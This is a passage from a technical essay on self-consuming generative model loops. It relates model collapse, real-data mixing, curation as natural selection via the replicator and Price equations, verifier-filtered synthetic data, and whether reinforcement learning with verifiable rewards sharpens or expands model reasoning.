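These results don't establish how much real data a developer would need. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, derives an answer from population genetics by treating real data as immigrants. Gilestro starts with the Wright-Fisher process but has each model train on *n* samples of its predecessor's output plus *m* fresh samples of real data. Diversity is still the probability that two random picks differ.

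If real samples are a small minority, we can find the balance in two steps. Resampling removes about 1/*n* of the current diversity *H* in each generation. A random pair of training items includes a real one with probability of about 2*m*/*n*, and such pairs have the source's diversity *H*\* on average. The gain is therefore about (2*m*/*n*)(*H*\* − *H*). Setting the gain equal to the loss, *n* cancels, which leaves

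H ≈ H* · 2m/(2m + 1).

One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten preserve 95%. These figures hold whether the other samples number two hundred or two million, because adding synthetic samples dilutes the real ones but reduces drift by the same factor. The diversity preserved therefore depends on the number of real samples rather than their share. Conservation biologists have long used a similar rule that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from losing too much variety. Diversity rises smoothly with the number of real samples, so there is no threshold of real data that separates safety from collapse.

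Ten real samples per generation preserve 95% of diversity as measured by *H*, but they are too few for most purposes because *H* depends mostly on common items. The chance that *m* real samples miss an item of frequency *p* is again about e^(−mp), so a developer needs about 1/*p* real samples per generation for a 63% chance of including it, and about 3/*p* for a 95% chance. If one document in 10,000 describes a rare disease, that means 10,000 or 30,000 real documents in every generation. Ten documents would include the disease about once in a thousand generations. Gilestro treats 1/*p* as a minimum, because the next round of sampling can lose a single copy again.

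It therefore helps to choose the real data carefully. In one simulation, Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics. When all the real data came from one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived. When the same amount was spread evenly over all ten, only 7% of rare items survived. The source also has to stay intact. When a lineage's own collapsed output became the reference for later generations, the lineage never recovered what it had lost.

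Gilestro tested the idea on an autoencoder, a type of image generator, using thirty kinds of handwritten digit (the digits 0 to 9 in three stroke thicknesses). After fifteen generations without real data, it produced only one blurred shape. With about 10% real digits in each generation, it kept all thirty.

This was about twice the share that preserved 95% of diversity in the simulation, because the autoencoder concentrated on its most common shapes and lost rare ones faster than sampling alone would. Networks that generated sequences collapsed more slowly than the formula predicted, because they gave some probability to items they had never been trained on, but this also meant they kept producing spurious ones. They could retain every kind of item and still get the proportions wrong, so counting the surviving kinds made them look better than they were. In one of these networks, the benefit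 of real data grew gradually over the whole range of shares that Gilestro tried, whereas diversity in the simulation levelled off after a few percent.

These departures limit the claim that only the number of real samples matters, which holds for drift but not for learner bias. *n* cancels because drift weakens as samples get larger, but bias does not weaken. If each model shifts its output by *b* and a share *g* of the next training set is real, the output settles *b*/*g* away from the truth. That is 10*b* when 10% of the data is real and 100*b* when 1% is, regardless of the number of real samples.

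Fine-tuning experiments by Kazdan and colleagues fit this picture. They trained Gemma 2 on many mixtures of real and synthetic answers to users' requests. The number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in error, and the proportion of real examples explained 34%. Using both measures predicted error better than using either alone. When there were more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made the model worse. Models trained only on real examples sometimes did better than models trained on mixtures with ten times as many real examples.

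### What real data cannot add

Most of these loops start from a single batch of real data and never receive another. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, point out that the synthetic data in such a loop cannot contain more information than that batch. They compare the loop to the bootstrap, a statistical method that repeatedly resamples a dataset to estimate how uncertain a result is, without adding new data.

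Fresh real data helps. Suppose a developer estimates an average each round from a new real batch and an equally large synthetic batch from the previous model, then deletes the old real data, perhaps because a privacy law requires it. For this case, He and colleagues proved that the best weight for the real batch is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The squared error then settles at about 62% of what it would be using the new real batch alone. The synthetic data helps because it carries information from the deleted real batches, though keeping those batches would work better still.

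Some loops get closer to the source than a model trained once on the real data. Kazdan and colleagues found this when they estimated simple shapes from scattered points, apparently because synthetic points filled the gaps between real ones. A learner whose assumptions suit the source can make better use of a limited sample, but its target is still the source. For language models, *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) found that adding a training example with a new real question helped more than adding one with another answer to an existing question. On physics problems this held at every budget, probably because more answers to the same few questions eventually teach the model little that is new.

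Real data keeps variants from being lost by restoring them in roughly the proportions found in the source. In dual-inheritance theory, this is migration, and it favours no variant over another. If 30% of the people who answer questions about badly sorted dates give the wrong cause, a steady supply of their posts will keep the correct explanation in circulation, but it will also keep the wrong ones at about 30%. That share will fall only if something in the loop treats right and wrong answers differently.

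## Is filtering a model's outputs mathematically the same as selection?

Midjourney, an image-generation service, gives users four pictures for each request and lets them enlarge any they like. The training dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures, so a model that trains on it learns from pictures that people picked over the alternatives. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out where this leads over many generations. Evolutionary biologists were already using the paper's central equation.

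### From a pick to an equation

Each round of their setup has three steps. The current model draws *K* outputs. A curator picks one of them with probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how strongly the curator prefers output *x*. The next model then trains on a large number of these picks, but not on the rewards or the rejected outputs. The exponential turns differences in reward into ratios. If one output's reward is 0.69 higher than another's, the curator is about twice as likely to pick it.

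Let p(x) be the share of *x* in the current model's output and p′(x) its share in the next model's. Ferbach and colleagues assume that the next model reproduces the picks exactly, so p′(x) is simply the probability that a pick is *x*. A batch of *K* candidates contains K·p(x) copies of *x* on average. If *K* is large, the values of e^r in the batch add up to about K·E[e^r], where E[e^r] is the average over the model's output. Each copy of *x* therefore wins with probability of about e^r(x)/(K·E[e^r]). Multiplying the two, *K* cancels:

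p′(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r].

Now suppose that *x* is a variant in a population of animals and that its fitness f(x) is the average number of offspring it leaves. Its share of the next generation is its share of all offspring, which is

p′(x) = p(x) · f(x) / E[f].

If we set f = e^r, this equation is identical to the replicator equation for separate generations. When there are two variants and one is fitter by a small fraction *b*, the replicator equation also gives almost exactly the formula for potters who prefer to copy the better pot, p′ = p + b·p(1 − p).

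Suppose a model gives weak, fair and strong answers with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitness of 1, 2 and 4. Mean fitness is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.9. With a very large batch size *K*, the new shares are 0.5/1.9, 0.6/1.9 and 0.8/1.9. Smaller batches also shift the shares toward fitter answers, but less strongly.

| Candidates per pick | Weak | Fair | Strong | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before curation | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
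| 2 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 2.36 |
| Very many | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 2.58 |

A strong answer can win only in the batches where it appears, so when each batch has only a few candidates, *K*, the answer's share can grow by at most a factor of *K* in one round. An answer's chances of winning also depend on which other answers the model tends to produce. Biologists call this frequency-dependent fitness, and it still counts as selection.

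### Fisher's theorem and the Price equation

Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930) gives the speed of this process. After one round, mean fitness is E[f²]/E[f]. Subtracting the old mean, E[f], leaves

change in mean fitness = Var(f) / E[f].

The variance in our example is 1.29. Dividing it by 1.90 gives 0.68, which is the rise from 1.90 to 2.58. Selection is therefore faster when outputs differ more in fitness.

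Ferbach and colleagues proved a weaker version of this for any *K*. In their lemma, the mean of e^r rises by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the highest possible value of e^r. With a large *K*, this guarantees a rise of only 0.32 in our example. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) replaces the maximum with the mean for large *K*, which gives Fisher's expression, but states it as a lower bound rather than an equality.

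The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, extends this to any trait *z* we can measure, such as the length of an answer:

change in mean z = Cov(f/E[f], z) + E[(f/E[f]) · Δz].

The covariance in the first term is the effect of selection, and it is positive if fitter variants tend to have more of the trait. In the second term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a variant and its copies, so this term covers everything that happens to the trait during copying. If copying is perfect, this term is zero, and replacing *z* with fitness gives Fisher's theorem.

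Fitness here means only how likely the curator is to pick an output, so a curator who misjudges quality will spread the wrong traits as reliably as the right ones. The covariance term also covers hitchhiking traits, which the curator never considered. Ferbach and colleagues saw this when they rewarded generated pictures for how confidently a classifier could label them, whatever the label. The kinds of object that were easier to label made up a growing share of the pictures over the rounds.

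The Price equation splits any change in an average into two parts and assumes nothing about the cause, so a fit with it isn't evidence of selection. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses it to derive Bayesian updating, Newton's method and the gradient descent that trains neural networks. The replicator equation isn't unique to biology either, since it is also Bayes' rule, with the old shares as the prior and e^r as the likelihood. The case for calling curation selection therefore rests on its mechanism, which combines variation, differential retention and inheritance. We can then use the equations to predict what happens.

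### Where the loop ends

Each round multiplies an output's share by its fitness again, so after *t* rounds its share is proportional to p₀(x)·f(x)^t, where p₀ is the first model's distribution. In our example, with a large *K*, this gives:

| Round | Weak | Fair | Strong | Mean fitness | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.90 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 26% | 32% | 42% | 2.58 | 1.61 |
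| 2 | 10% | 24% | 65% | 3.20 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 95.3% | 3.90 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 0.15% | 99.85% | 4.00 | 0.006 |

Variance rises at first because strong answers start out rare, but it then falls to zero and progress stops. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the variance vanishes for any fixed reward and any *K* of at least 2, as long as the first model gives some probability to the best outputs. In the limit, the model produces only the highest-reward outputs, in the same relative proportions as in the first model.

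Curation removes differences in reward, and how much other variety it removes depends on the criterion. If the reward records only whether a program passes its tests, all passing programs have the same fitness, and the loop keeps them all. If the reward instead grades outputs finely by taste, there may be a single best output, and the loop converges on it.

An answer that the first model can't produce never gains a share, so the loop can only converge on the best outputs that model could already produce. Suppose an excellent answer has a fitness of 8 and a share of one in a million. The equation predicts that it will overtake the strong answers after 18 rounds. But a developer who generates 50,000 outputs in the first round has only about a 5% chance of generating it even once, so drift will probably remove it before selection can act.

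Ferbach and colleagues tested the prediction on an image generator trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and the curation rule kept 2,500. The reward for each picture was five times the probability that a separate classifier assigned to "airplane". Within ten rounds, the generator produced almost nothing but airplanes.

### Curation as reinforcement learning

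The same limit appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its usual form, developers look for the model *p* that maximises

E[r] − β · KL(p‖p₀).

The KL divergence measures how far *p* has moved from the starting model p₀, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving. The best *p* is proportional to p₀(x)·e^(r(x)/β). After *t* rounds of curation with a large *K*, the model's distribution is proportional to p₀(x)·e^(t·r(x)). The two distributions are the same if β = 1/t, as Ferbach and colleagues point out. Five rounds of curation therefore have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.2, which in our example also gives 95% strong answers.

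The result is surprising because the procedures look so different. In one, an algorithm raises a score while a penalty limits the increase. In the other, each model imitates the outputs people kept from the previous one, and nobody computes a score. In practice, a developer using the first procedure chooses β and can raise it if the model starts to produce strange outputs. When the loop runs through the web, nobody sets the equivalent β, and it falls with every generation.

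### Selection with migration

Real data slows this process and stops it short of the limit. If a fraction *g* of each training set is real, with distribution p_real, and the rest consists of curated outputs, then

p′(x) = g · p_real(x) + (1 − g) · p(x) · f(x) / E[f].

Zhao and colleagues solved this case of selection with migration for a large *K*. The shares settle at

p(x) = g · p_real(x) / (1 − (1 − g) · f(x)/F),

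where *F* is the mean fitness at the balance point. If the real data has the same shares as our first model, the example comes out as follows.

| Real share of training data | Weak | Fair | Strong | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.90 |
| 50% | 31% | 24.5% | 44.5% | 2.58 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 87.5% | 3.68 |
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 |

Selection continues at the balance point, but migration, the addition of real data, cancels its effect. When half the data is real, the curators' picks have a mean fitness of 3.26 in every round, and mixing them with real data at 1.90 brings the mean back to 2.58. A developer can maintain diversity by adding real data, but this lowers the average reward.

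Real data also makes the loop less sensitive to small preferences. Zhao and colleagues proved that without real data, a tiny change in the rewards can completely change the outcome. Suppose two equally common outputs differ in fitness by 1%. After 500 rounds of pure curation, the fitter one makes up more than 99% of the total. If half the data is real, its share settles at 50.25%.

It is less clear how much real data the loop needs. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if curated outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training set. For Midjourney's four pictures, that would mean more than 75% real data. Zhao and colleagues proved that the loop settles on a single outcome under the same condition, but for very large *K* they found that any amount of real data was enough, provided the best outputs occur in it. The 1/*K* limit may therefore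 come from the method of proof rather than a real threshold, and Zhao and colleagues leave the question open. When Ferbach and colleagues used two real pictures for every curated one, the CIFAR-10 classes stayed about equally common, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

### Curators who disagree

So far every curator has had the same preferences, but disagreement alone doesn't change the outcome. In the model Zhao and colleagues studied, each candidate's appeal varies at random from one viewing to the next. With a large *K*, only a candidate's average appeal matters, so each output still has one fitness and the fittest one still takes over.

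The result changes if curators have consistent but different tastes. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, presented this case at the International Conference on Machine Learning. For each pick, a curator with reward r₁ makes the choice with probability *q*, and one with reward r₂ makes it otherwise. With a large *K*, the update is

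p′(x) = p(x) · [q · e^r₁(x)/Z₁ + (1 − q) · e^r₂(x)/Z₂],

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂ over the model's current output. Because each taste has its own average, each group of curators controls a fixed share of the picks, no matter how rare its favourites are.

Suppose 70% of curators are ten times as likely to pick A as B, and the other 30% are ten times as likely to pick B. When B is rare, its share roughly triples each round because the minority strongly prefers it. The shares eventually settle at 74% for A and 26% for B. If both groups instead picked by a weighted average of their rewards, A would take over completely. As the groups' preferences diverge further, the shares approach 70% and 30%.

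Falahati and colleagues prove that the loop keeps both kinds of output under four main conditions:

- The outputs that score near the top for one taste don't overlap with those that score near the top for the other, and the first model produces some of each.
- Each group of curators gives a low enough reward to the other's favourites. In our example, B would disappear if less than about 9% of curators preferred it.
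- Every other output loses ground in every round.
- Each pick is from a very large number of candidates.

The third condition is that no good compromise exists. If our curators were evenly split between A and B, each group's mean fitness would settle at 5.5. A third output with a fitness of 7 for both groups would then spread until it replaced A and B entirely. Falahati and colleagues observed something similar in a simulation with two preferred points on a plane. The model kept a cluster near each point when the points were far apart, but collapsed to a compromise between them when they were less than about two units apart.

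The fourth condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose a fraction *m* of curators always pick B when they can, and the others never do. When B has a tiny share *s*, a batch of *K* outputs contains it with probability about K·s, so its next share is about m·K·s. B therefore grows from a tiny share only if *m* is greater than 1/K. If curators compare two outputs at a time, as raters often do in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the majority's favourite takes over completely. With four candidates, a 30% minority keeps its favourite in circulation, but at a share of only 12%.

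Falahati and colleagues also describe the limit as a bargain. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, a fair agreement maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without one. The weighted version raises each gain to a power that reflects the party's influence. Let α be the share of A-type outputs, and measure each side's gain from the point where the model produces only the other side's favourites. Each gain is then proportional to the side's own share, so the product is proportional to

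α^q · (1 − α)^(1−q),

which is highest at α = q. When the tastes are far enough apart, the loop settles at this point. But the size of the rewards has dropped out of the calculation, so any rule that divides output in proportion to the number of curators would pass the same test. A minority that cares intensely gets no more than one that barely cares.

The experiments support the general idea better than the exact prediction. Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment for 25 rounds, with each taste favouring a different class of picture. We can convert their reported diversity into the number of equally common classes that would give the same value. The Fréchet inception distance measures image quality by how far generated pictures are from real ones, so lower is better.

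| Curators' tastes | Effective number of classes | Distance from real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, split 30/70 | 1.0 | 83.2 |
| Two, split 40/60 | 2.2 | 80.2 |
| Two, split 50/50 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Five, split equally | 5.4 | 35.9 |

More tastes preserved more classes. This explains part of the improvement in quality, since the real pictures cover ten classes and a generator that makes five of them will match better than one that makes a single class. In the second row, the minority's class almost disappeared, although the theory predicts a 30/70 mixture when tastes are well separated, which would count as 1.8 classes. With an even split, more classes survived than the two favoured ones. The stable mixture seems more fragile in a trained network than in the equations.

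In a test closer to current practice, Falahati and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds on its own curated answers. They used one automated score for helpfulness and another for safety. Curating for helpfulness alone made the answers less safe, and curating for safety alone made them less helpful. Alternating between the scores kept both at competitive levels. It also kept the wording more varied, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under a single score.

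### What the identity leaves out

The replicator equation assumes that the next model copies the selected outputs perfectly, but real models don't, so the second term of the Price equation isn't zero. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives this term for a population with mutation and shows that mean fitness can then fall despite selection.

In our example, copying errors can outweigh selection. Suppose strong answers depend on delicate reasoning, and the next model reproduces them correctly only 45% of the time and otherwise gives a weak answer. In the first round, selection raises mean fitness by 0.68, but copying errors lower it by 0.69. The errors also change the long-run outcome. Strong answers have a fitness of 4, but only 45% of their copies are strong, so they multiply at an effective rate of 1.8. Fair answers, which the model copies perfectly,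 multiply at 2 and eventually take over. Harris describes the biological counterpart as "survival of the flattest". A population on a low, broad fitness peak can outcompete one on a high, narrow peak, where mutations keep pushing offspring to lower fitness. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

Copying can also add something. A model that learns from many correct programs may write one that none of its predecessors could have written. Then the second term may be positive, and the loop is no longer limited to what the first model could produce. We can't tell from the equation which sign to expect. Harris's model concerns AI systems that design their successors, which could differ greatly from one generation to the next. He proves that fitness reaches its highest attainable value if fitness is bounded and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy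 of itself. Without such assumptions, fitness can shrink to zero.

Finite training sets also bring back drift. As a rule of thumb, population geneticists expect selection to outweigh drift when the number of samples times the fitness advantage is well above 1. With 2,500 picks per round, a 1% advantage is large enough to outweigh drift, but a 0.01% advantage is not. Even a variant with a 10% advantage over the rest will be lost by chance more than four times in five if it starts as a single picked output.

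The replicator equation also allows rewards to change from round to round, but the results about where the loop ends assume fixed rewards. People's tastes may well change as they see more of what models produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this by moving users' preferences a small step towards the average features of the latest model's output after each round. Without real data, any single output can then become a stable end point, at which the model produces nothing else and users have come to prefer it. An output that starts with a large enough lead in both the model and users' preferences will take over, even if users with different initial tastes would have settled on something else. Fisher's theorem still holds within each round, but the reward that rises is based on users' current preferences, and they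 might have judged the final output poorly by their original standards.

Wei and colleagues also proved that with enough real data, the outcome is the same from every starting point. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the generator's output became more than 95% airplanes after 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes, and cats took over when users preferred cats. With 90% real data, the classes stayed about equally common in both cases. These runs are weak evidence about changing tastes, because preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, and fixed preferences for airplanes and cats would have produced the same two winners. The proof also doesn't cover the experiment, because at the strength of preference used there, its condition holds only if fewer than one picture in ten billion is synthetic. Wei and colleagues note that this is a worst-case bound.

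Their most practical result concerns which real data to add. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, even though users initially preferred airplanes. When half of the training data was real data spread equally over all ten classes, all four fell short, at 6% to 8%. A mixture with only a third real data, chosen to favour the four classes, kept each of them above 8% with a similar trade-off.

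## When does a verifier make a model better than the one that produced its data?

Curation makes whatever the curator rewards more common. If the curator rewards correct answers and can recognise them, a model trained on the curated data may answer correctly more often than the model that produced the data. This is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check.

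### Good answers that the model can't pick out

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how large this advantage can be. They trained a small network on 200,000 solved examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices (five numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space), and counted an answer as correct if its error was below 1%. When the network gave one answer per matrix, choosing the likeliest token at each step, it was right 20.2% of the time. When it kept 50 candidates, at least one was right for 60.4% of the matrices. But the candidate it rated most probable was right for only 19.2%, so the network often produced a correct answer without giving it the highest probability.

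The researchers then added a verifier that checked answers against the true eigenvalues. The first network gave one answer for each new random matrix, and the verifier kept only the answers within 1% of the true values. A new network trained on up to 10 million of these was right nearly twice as often as the first. Without the verifier, a network trained on 10 million answers did worse than the first, despite having 50 times as many training examples.

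Each matrix had only one answer here, so if that answer was wrong, the verifier could only discard the matrix. The new network must therefore have generalised from the correct examples to matrices that the first network got wrong, which the replicator equation alone would not predict. The result also depended on which network was trained. In a related test with a 2% tolerance, the original network was right about 66% of the time. Fine-tuning it on a million answers, each selected from 50 candidates, raised this to 74%, but a network trained from scratch on the same data reached 84%.

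### How unreliable can the verifier be?

Few verifiers know the right answer in advance. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the generated answers are wrong, and that a verifier accepts correct answers at a rate φ and wrong ones at a rate ψ. Correct answers then outnumber wrong ones in the training set if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means that *p* must be below

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1, so the threshold is 50%. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the threshold to 75%.

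| Wrong answers before filtering | Correct share of training set, no filter | Correct share with this verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 30% | 56% |
| 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 43% |

Feng and colleagues proved that a simple classifier with two labels and unlimited data learns the right labels below this threshold and exactly the opposite labels above it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. A verifier that accepts 9% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones has the same threshold as ours, but the developer has to generate ten times as many answers.

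On the eigenvalue task, a less accurate verifier was enough. When the researchers made the verifier accept some wrong answers too, new networks began to beat the original at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting 54% of wrong answers. The original network was wrong about 80% of the time, so only a third of the training set would then have been correct. At that error rate, the theorem would require a verifier that accepts fewer than 25% of wrong answers. With two labels, all wrong answers to a question are the same, whereas wrong eigenvalues can differ from the truth in many ways and probably reinforce one another less.

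A verifier also has to suit the model whose output it judges. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They trained new models on selections of these summaries and scored the new models' output by word overlap with the professional summaries. The best selector used the professional summaries directly, and training on the eighth it ranked highest gave a better model than training on all the professional summaries. Llama-3, a newer model, wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but selected among Llama-2's summaries about as well as chance. Llama-2 was better than Llama-3 at selecting among them.

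Both models selected the summaries they gave the highest probability, which is different from judging quality. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn and also gained from articles outside its original training set. The experiment shows that skill at a task doesn't make a model good at selecting data by this method, but the result might have differed if Llama-3 had graded the summaries explicitly.

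### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a direct measure of a verifier's usefulness. If J(f) is the average accuracy of a generator *f*, and a verifier *g* filters or reweights its answers, then the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f).

In the second row of the table above, the gap is 56% − 30%, or 26 percentage points. This gap is the selection term of the Price equation, with accuracy as the trait. The next model improves by at least the gap minus any accuracy it loses in training. Song and colleagues point out that improvement requires answers of varying quality, a verifier whose scores carry information about quality, and a next model that reproduces the filtered answers faithfully. These three requirements correspond to variation, differential retention and inheritance, the conditions for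 selection.

The gap varies greatly between tasks. When Song and colleagues had language models judge their own answers to trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every model size, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise it either. On 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, small models gained nothing, apparently because they couldn't check a completed grid, even though that takes far less work than filling one in. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, solved 8.8% of the puzzles, but about 26% of the solutions it accepted were correct.

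The researchers also paired different generators and verifiers. Larger verifiers produced a larger gap, while larger generators produced a smaller one because their mistakes were harder to spot. This makes it more likely that Llama-3's poor result came from the selection method. When models repeatedly verified their own answers to maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

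### Repeated rounds end at the verifier's own values

An external verifier can keep adding information for longer, but its mistakes accumulate too. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences for linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their verifier has its own estimate of the truth and accepts any answer close enough to what that estimate predicts.

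Suppose a model has to learn a single number whose true value is 10. Its first estimate is 8, so it produces answers scattered around 8. A verifier whose own estimate is 10.5 accepts mostly the higher ones, and the next model's estimate therefore falls somewhere between 8 and 10.5. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's value, we get:

| Round | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
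| 1 | 9.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 9.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 10.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 10.42 | 0.42 |
| Limit | 10.50 | 0.50 |

The first two rounds bring large gains, but then the estimate passes the truth and gets worse. The model still ends up better than it began, because the verifier's error is smaller than the model's original error. If the first estimate had been 9.8, the model would have ended up worse. The developer can't find the best round from the verifier's decisions alone, because the verifier keeps accepting more answers even as the estimate gets worse.

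Yi and colleagues proved that the distance to the verifier's value shrinks in this way, apart from sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the value the estimates converge to. Filtering also reduces variance. If several developers started from different small samples, their first estimates would differ, and a shared verifier would bring them closer together. A single round improves the model if this reduction in variance outweighs the bias the verifier adds.

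The first tests used simulated regressions. With 100 real and 800 synthetic examples, one round of training on filtered data improved the model when the verifier's estimate was close to the truth and made it worse when the estimate was far off. Over 60 rounds, a biased verifier led the model to the verifier's own values, while filtering with an unbiased verifier consistently produced a better model than not filtering.

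For the second test, the researchers trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. Their verifier was a network that estimated whether a picture was real, and its strongest version was trained on 60,000 real digits. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated pictures of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the best generator had a Fréchet inception distance of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 digits (lower is better). Through accept-or-reject decisions alone, the generator had gained much of what the verifier learned from pictures that weren't in the generator's own training data. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

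The third test used news summaries and a small language model, SmolLM2. Over 15 rounds, the researchers kept the one-eighth of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model's score rose at first and then levelled off, while without filtering it fluctuated around its starting value.

Only the regression shows a model settling on a verifier's mistaken values. The other two models levelled off as the theory predicts, but possibly for other reasons. Yi and colleagues mention one, the limited variety in 500 digits.

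Even a verifier with access to the truth can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, also studied linear regression and found that when the model's own error is larger than the random variation in its answers, the filter tends to keep questions the model already answers well, which leaves the next model little to learn. Moderate random variation helps, because a model that is wrong about a question will sometimes give an acceptable answer by chance. Strict filters also leave fewer examples. When fine-tuning changed only some of the model's parameters, tightening the filter first lowered the error and then raised it.

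Sample size also matters over many rounds. In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) proved that if the number of accepted examples per round stays constant, there is at least a one in four chance that the model remains a fixed distance short of the best reward, however many rounds it trains. If the number grows, the model can get as close as we like. Near the best reward, the remaining differences between outputs are small, so drift can cancel selection unless samples get larger. Increasing the number over time also worked better in their experiments with image denoising and maths problems.

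### Training on checkable answers

Developers have used such loops to improve reasoning for several years. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. Singh and colleagues later repeated the sampling and fine-tuning in a method called ReST-EM. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, attention has shifted to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes several solutions to each problem, often eight, and a program checks the final answers against the known one or runs tests on the code. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less so.

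Models can also generate the tasks used for training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Training only on these tasks substantially improved results on other agent benchmarks, while training only on coding and search did not.

Researchers agree that this kind of training raises accuracy on the first try. They disagree about whether models learn to solve new problems or only become more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. To tell the two apart, they give a model many tries. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

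pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. A model's coverage is the share of problems it solves at least once in a large number of tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the case for sharpening. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a few tries, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version. In one training run, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256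 tries fell.

Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 grade-school maths problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. They also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions did solve problems that its base model couldn't. In that case, new variants came from outside the loop, as in migration.

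Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves problem A on 20% of tries and problem B on 1%. Its average first-try accuracy is 10.5%, and its coverage at 256 tries is about 96%. If training raises the success rate on A to 90% but the rate on B falls to zero, accuracy rises to 45% and coverage drops to 50%. Training can easily fail to reinforce correct solutions to B, because a batch of eight attempts contains one only about 8% of the time.

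Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage usually falls but dispute the conclusion. A model that solves a problem on one try in eight is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256 tries. More training on that problem can't raise coverage, but it can still reduce the variety of solutions. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 7,500 problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth pass, average first-try accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved.

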